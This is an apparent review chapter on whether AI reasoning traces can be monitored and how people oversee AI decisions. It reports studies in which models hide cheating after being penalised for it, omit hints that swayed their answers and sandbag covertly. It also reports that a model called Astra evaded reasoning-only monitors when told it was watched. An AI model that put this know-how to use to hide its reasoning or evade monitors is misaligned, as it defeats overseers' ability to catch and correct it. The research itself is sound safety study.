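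The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters raises a more testable doubt, that the results may depend on the texts Goodfire used. An average rise in error of 2.9% could hide much larger failures on unusual inputs, because a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts hardly affects the average. The writer suggests repeating the experiments on nonsense text, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to get around the model's safeguards. The writer also proposes that any explanation of a model's behaviour should predict more than a person could by just reading the prompt.

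## Does a model's written reasoning show why it acts?

Investigators who cannot read a model's activations can often read its chain of thought. Reading it takes no special tools and works on transcripts far too long for natural language autoencoders. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on it heavily, as do the automatic monitors that OpenAI now runs on its agents. But a model may write down reasons that did not drive its behaviour, or leave out ones that did. Tests in 2026 also found that one of the newest models writes down less of the information a monitor needs.

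### Why written reasoning can be informative

A language model has a fixed number of layers and normally works through them once for each token it writes. A calculation with more dependent steps than the model has layers does not fit into one pass, but the model can continue it by writing down an intermediate result and reading that back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token, and up to about 100,000 over a thousand tokens. On a hard enough problem, some of the work therefore has to pass through the text.

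*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring a chain of thought can work. The other is that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

Developers can also help by rewarding only the final result in reinforcement learning and leaving the reasoning ungraded. Training then puts no direct pressure on a coding agent to stop writing sentences such as "I'll make the test pass without fixing the fault". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to supervise it. He adds that this approach cannot be expected to expose bad tendencies that work without written reasoning.

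In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read coding agents' reasoning and look for signs that they were cheating at their tasks. This was far more effective than monitoring only the agents' actions, and it worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. When the researchers penalised the agents for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agents learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

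### The experiments with planted hints

A model may also write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with biased prompts, in which either the correct answer to every worked example was (A) or the user suggested an answer. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 arguments that the researchers read mentioned the bias.

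In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether models use their written reasoning at all in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks it often did, but on others the written reasoning had little effect. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

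Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Later models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which gave researchers some hope that their reasoning would be more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a note implying that someone had obtained the answer without permission. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

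The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps, so these experiments tested written reasoning where it was least likely to be informative. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has to work through many more steps. The results still show that when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a motive, a monitor cannot treat that as evidence that the model lacks the motive.

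### Faithful and monitorable

Reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. The written reasoning is not fully faithful, because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

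They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and difficult or even impossible to measure, so they prefer to ask whether the reasoning is monitorable, meaning that an observer can use it to tell a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Reasoning can fail to be monitorable because it leaves out the relevant information, which is a failure of faithfulness, or because the monitor cannot understand the information it contains.

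Monitorability is a sensible standard for someone who wants to catch an agent misbehaving. An engineer who wants to repair the agent may need more, since a monitor can correctly predict that the agent will cheat without identifying what in its training led to the cheating. Monitorability also depends on the question being asked. The same passage of reasoning may make it obvious that an agent edited a test file but give no indication that a remark by the user prompted the edit.

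### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's researchers proposed a measure in a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the 13 evaluations they built, which are of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer.
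- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems, and ask whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that can be checked independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether a monitor can predict it.

The score combines how often the monitor is right about cases with the property and how often it is right about cases without it:

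$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{hit rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$

Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning from 1,000 runs of the coding agent, which cheated in 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 runs with cheating and 90 of the 900 without. Its hit rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1, so it scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would score 1 × 0 = 0. One that flagged nothing would also score 0, even though it would classify 90% of the runs correctly. Flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

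A monitor with a good score may still not be good enough in practice. If the agent cheats in only one run in a thousand, a batch of 100,000 runs would contain 100 dishonest ones. The same monitor, still scoring 0.72, would catch 80 of them but also raise 9,990 false alarms on honest runs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

In intervention tests, a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint, so researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 18 runs with the hint and 6 without it, the hint raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.6. The hint then accounts for about two-thirds of the 18 answers, and researchers should not expect a monitor to find evidence of its influence in the rest.

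With so few runs, a chance difference can look like a real effect. In one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so there was little sandbagging for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether there is a real effect and calculate the score from the other 40%.

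The original study found that most leading models were fairly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at their actions and answers in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability. The main exception to these results was a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

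The study also found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the small model needs more computing power and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the "monitorability tax".

### The decline in 2026

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere publicly agreed that this kind of monitoring might not last. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), called it "a new and fragile opportunity". For a while it seemed fairly robust. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reported that 13 models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. This ability is called controllability. Low controllability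 helps monitors because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, described a sharp change from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra separately.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
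|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagging caught from the reasoning alone, when told to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The time in the third row measures difficulty. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high, because the model's training data may have included some of the problems.

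Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because it wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared passages of similar length, the gap mostly closed as the passages got longer. It remained in two groups of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the patient had offered an opinion. In those tests, the planted change influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning, much as in the 2023 experiments.

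Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, but those that saw only actions and final answers did better. In the health tests this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often. Some of the other gains came from flaws in the tests, or from Astra hiding its misconduct less skilfully than Sol.

OpenAI then ran tests in which it instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only a model's reasoning. In one hacking test, such a monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored. The monitor then missed a substantial share of them, while a monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught every successful attack. Access to actions helps less with sandbagging, because a deliberate failure looks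 like an honest one, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems in secret during a coding task, a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI inferred that Astra could probably evade monitoring only on misconduct that needs no written reasoning. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this does not follow. Someone planning a revolution can safely write train times in a notebook that the police will read, and a model could likewise use its written reasoning for the innocent parts of a harmful task. The mathematics test does not rule this out, because every step of a secret calculation was suspicious during a coding task.

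OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's evidence about alignment came from reading Astra's reasoning. That evidence is weaker if the reasoning has become less informative, though evidence from Astra's actions is less affected.

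The trend apparently extends beyond one company. Anthropic's interpretability team said it changed direction partly because models were getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

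### Why is it happening?

Pachocki gives three causes:

1. Agents now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free from supervision.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, lets models do more without writing anything down.

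OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) used two stand-ins rather than relying on monitorability scores: how capable a model is without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased capability without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The study calls both stand-ins imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

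The measure of pretraining in that study is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. One plausible explanation is that people often write down a result without showing how they reached it, so a model that predicts the result well has to do some of that work internally.

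This is awkward for developers because much of the purpose of pretraining is to reduce perplexity. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make written reasoning less informative, even at a company that never grades it.

The finding about reinforcement learning is newer. OpenAI's 2025 study found that it did little harm. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's March work on controllability found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning. Astra, however, gained control over its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI had not warned of this effect in earlier models and was still investigating the cause when it released Astra. The company was fairly confident that it had not graded Astra's reasoning to any significant degree.

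### The dispute over recurrent depth

Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once. A model with 100 layers that ran half of them twice would take about 150 steps in sequence before each token instead of 100, so it could do more computation before writing anything. At the extreme, this could let a model reason almost entirely in activations, which researchers call "neuralese".

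Several safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He was mainly concerned that OpenAI or others would extend the technique until written reasoning was useless for oversight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research added that outsiders would find it harder to know whether OpenAI was being safe.

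Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He said he wanted to keep confused reporting from leading other companies to abandon monitorability. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change. His answer relieved some critics. A factor of two is small compared with what written reasoning adds, since a thousand tokens multiply the available steps by about a thousand.

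The remaining disagreement is about how much of Astra's decline the technique explains. OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in capability and says that architectural changes contributed little. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI believes this, but argues that the decline is too large for a jump in capability alone to explain. From past trends, the paper estimates that Astra should have managed problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. It suggests that recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the reasoning or some other change in training contributed.

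This gap is suggestive, but it depends on extrapolating a trend from a few models and on a measurement that AISI thought might be inflated. OpenAI's November study slightly weakens the company's position, because it found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning that models don't write down. The study doesn't show how much such a change mattered in Astra. Outsiders would have difficulty finding out, because they cannot train a version of Astra without recurrent depth, and OpenAI does not plan to offer the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning.

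If recurrent depth is the main cause, developers could agree to limit it. If the cause is better pretraining, they would have to give up some capability or find another way to monitor their models.

### What might preserve it?

The oldest proposal is to leave the reasoning ungraded. Baker and colleagues' experiment supports it, because grading led their agents to hide their cheating. Companies have still graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least Anthropic's second such mistake. OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it had probably done little harm to monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during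 RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

Small amounts of accidental grading may therefore be tolerable, but avoiding grading is not enough to keep a model's reasoning informative. Astra's reasoning became less informative even though, as far as OpenAI can tell, nobody graded it to a significant extent.

A second proposal is to publish monitorability scores. OpenAI has promised to include them in the system cards of future reasoning models for as long as this monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It has also added scores for several older models and released most of the datasets so that other companies can report comparable figures. Publishing scores cannot stop monitorability from declining, but it let outsiders see Astra's decline on the day of release. draganover wants all leading developers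 to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without written reasoning.

The scores also have weaknesses. When instructed to, Astra made itself less monitorable on one test, though it could not make itself more monitorable. A misaligned model might therefore be able to distort the results. Better-behaved models also leave fewer cases of misbehavior to score. Finally, outside evaluators may not get the text they need. AISI intends to monitor summaries of Astra's reasoning in long simulated cyberattacks, but it found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

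Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with activations by training monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. This makes sense in principle, because activations can carry signs of cheating or test awareness that the model never writes down. But he reports no results, so the idea has less evidence behind it than the others. Many such monitors would also need labelled examples of misconduct for training, and covert sandbagging is hard to label for the same reason it is hard to catch.

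Some measures would work with existing models. OpenAI's 2025 study found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made it easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering these questions, rather than from the answers themselves. A developer could also accept the monitorability tax and use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI tested both measures on older models, which wrote more reasoning than Astra does.

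Developers might also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ carries information about its output $Y$:

$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model gives unsafe answers half the time, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given answer will be unsafe. If the reasoning lets the reader predict this correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits of information.

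The reward does not come from a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three. This is the most direct evidence that the damage can be repaired, but researchers had caused it deliberately, and a model like Astra may have lost monitorability for other reasons. A model could also earn the reward by announcing what it is about to do without giving its real motive. That would be enough for a monitor to stop a harmful action, but an investigator would still not know why the model chose it.

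## How well do people oversee AI, and do explanations help?

Someone still has to act on what a monitor finds. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach but let the evaluation continue. Human oversight depends on people getting such decisions right, often with little time and partial information. Experiments suggest that people frequently get them wrong, and that explanations help only under fairly narrow conditions.

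### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect (usually called "human in the loop"), watch a system that acts by itself and step in when necessary (usually called "human on the loop"), or review its results in bulk afterwards. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that these labels make a system sound safe while revealing almost nothing about what the person does or whether it has any effect.

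Human approval fails as oversight when people give it automatically. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported incomes with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

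A reviewer who wants to check an AI's work properly may not have time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

People are bad at overseeing automatic systems because they struggle to pay attention when nothing happens. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She was at fault, but US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, had described the underlying problem in 1983. A company installs an automatic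 system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well.

Bulk review can find patterns that nobody would notice case by case, such as a model refusing loans to women slightly more often than to similar men. But it comes too late for the people already refused, and it relies on records that may be one-sided. A bank finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell from repayment records that a model is wrongly refusing good applicants.

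### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
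- **Self-control:** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk, and no other goal gets in the way.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a program that ranks university applicants may need only an admissions committee that can ignore the ranking.

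*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes how banks commonly convert credit scores into traffic-light colors. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Most of these systems still follow fixed rules, but a bank could treat the loan model's score the same way.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a red light because her income has fallen, but it fell only because she is on parental leave. The front-desk employee who meets her knows this but has no authority over a clear refusal. The risk analyst can make exceptions but sees mainly yellow cases. One adviser told HIIG that a colleague had agreed to process a mortgage by hand for parents on leave, so exceptions happen, but only if somebody asks. If nobody does, no one has both the epistemic access and the causal power to correct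 a confident mistake.

Overseers can also have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. An analyst whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults has a similar conflict, since an applicant she refuses can't default.

Gaube and colleagues extend the analysis from one overseer to the whole organisation. Their framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, which for the bank means the lending decisions, the model, the staff who use it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer contains the people, tools and procedures for keeping the task layer safe. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and monitor the effects in a continuous loop.

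The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts, which might look like this at the bank:

| Type of oversight | Person | What she monitors | How she can intervene | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Risk analyst | Single applications with a yellow light | Overrule the score | Clear refusals never reach her |
| Systemic | Data scientist | Scores and repayments over many months | Retrain the model or move the cut-off | Refused applicants have no repayment record |
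| Compliance | Compliance officer | Complaints and audit records | Require retraining | She depends on what others report |

These layers are roles, so one person can belong to more than one. The analyst is in the task layer when she uses the score to decide on a loan, and in the oversight layer when she notices that the scores for self-employed people look wrong. She then alerts the data scientist because she cannot retrain the model herself.

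Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical but did not measure whether it improved oversight.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

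Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare such different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$g = \dfrac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$

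People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. For tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant.

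The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
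| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI, and their attempts to do so lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

This is discouraging for oversight, because AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since those experiments. But a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by making a few extra small mistakes may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster, and most of these experiments would not have detected that. The results also provide little evidence about monitoring AI or reviewing its outputs in bulk, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

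Health care shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. It also describes a more encouraging randomised study, in which people who used AI to screen cancer patients for clinical trials were as accurate as people who read the charts by hand, and much faster.

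Reviewers can also add their own bias, and Gaube and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) as evidence of this. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger test, the most relevant one for the bank. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" model did not.

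They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between 12 pairs of job or loan applicants. Some professionals had no AI advice, some had the fair model's advice and some had the generic model's. The advice came with an explanation based on LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case. The explanation showed how much each characteristic, including gender, counted for or against an applicant. The researchers also warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

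The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the discrimination, even though its cause was visible on the screen.

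Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, so blind trust does not explain why they absorbed the AI's bias. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whether it was fair or generic, but they relied on it too little to benefit from its accuracy. In later interviews, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first.

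### When explanations make things worse, and when they help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the hope that people will reject an AI's conclusion if an explanation shows them bad reasoning. It used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

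Professionals can react the same way. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate, which suggests that a simple explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

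Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people in such studies were making a reasonable choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check. In simplified form, a reviewer gains from checking when

$c < e \times B$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $e$ is the chance that the AI is wrong and $B$ is what she gains by catching a mistake. If catching a mistake is worth £1,000 to her and the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than £50 of her time. If the model improves and is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the limit falls to £5. An explanation can help by lowering $c$.

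They tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time gave them advice. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In large ones, which were very tedious to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too, so an explanation apparently has to save substantial effort to help. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more than harder ones, such as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it, as the inequality predicts.

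The main difference from the earlier experiments is that a person can check the highlighted path without solving the maze, and a wrong answer always comes with a visible fault, such as a path that crosses a wall. Few real explanations can be checked this way. If the bank's analyst learns that debt contributed 0.2 to an applicant's risk score, she still cannot tell whether the applicant would repay, even if the attribution method is technically sound. A coding agent can come closer by pointing to a test that its change now passes, but only if the agent has not tampered with the test.

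Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. They found that a typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions and never told participants which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. They compared the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone, and found:

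| | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People plausibly need to see when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer before they can learn which explanations to distrust, but the evidence for this is preliminary. The estimate with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so another difference between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues say that stronger conclusions need experiments that vary feedback directly.

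Even if the finding is right, the bank would struggle to use it. A borrower may take years to default, by which time the analyst has forgotten the application, and refused applicants provide no feedback. A radiologist whose hospital sends her the biopsy results has a much better chance to learn.

### Automation bias, lost skill and misplaced blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

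Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a system that works well, because it is then rational for people to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals they studied made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. A bank therefore has to measure how often its analysts accept wrong scores and how often they reject right ones, rather than assume that they trust the model too much.

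Overseers may also lose the skill that oversight requires. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people stay competent through practice, and that AI takes over that practice. In its example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out, which is the sort of error she is there to catch. This is plausible, and it would weaken oversight as the AI gets better. But the article offers no measurements of skill lost through AI oversight, and it notes that Anthropic, whose data show heavy AI use in skilled work, declines to predict widespread loss of skill.

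A different problem arises when an organisation gives someone responsibility without power. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

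An adviser in that position is not fully responsible for a bad classification under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because she lacked causal power. Overseers seem to share this intuition. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash and less causally connected to it than people who had one.

An organisation may still find it convenient to have someone to blame. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result", as quoted by Wilson and colleagues. An agency that would not have let an algorithm decide alone can add a human reviewer, then blame the reviewer for errors they had no real chance of catching.

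### Which remedies work?

One popular remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. This should prevent anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have already seen. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, and then pays more attention to facts that fit the rating.

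The evidence for making people think first is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. With these, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose software based on its analysts' preferences might well choose the wrong version. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. This comparison doesn't directly test whether clinicians should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but it suggests that they should assess the case themselves instead of only checking a finished answer.

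Another option is to expose overseers to deliberate errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at identifying them later. A bank could go further and mix applications with known wrong scores into an analyst's ordinary work. If she caught 30 out of 50, the bank would have an estimate of how well its oversight works, and she would get prompt feedback, which real loans cannot provide. However, the research concerns training, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The World Economic Forum article similarly proposes preserving skill through regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

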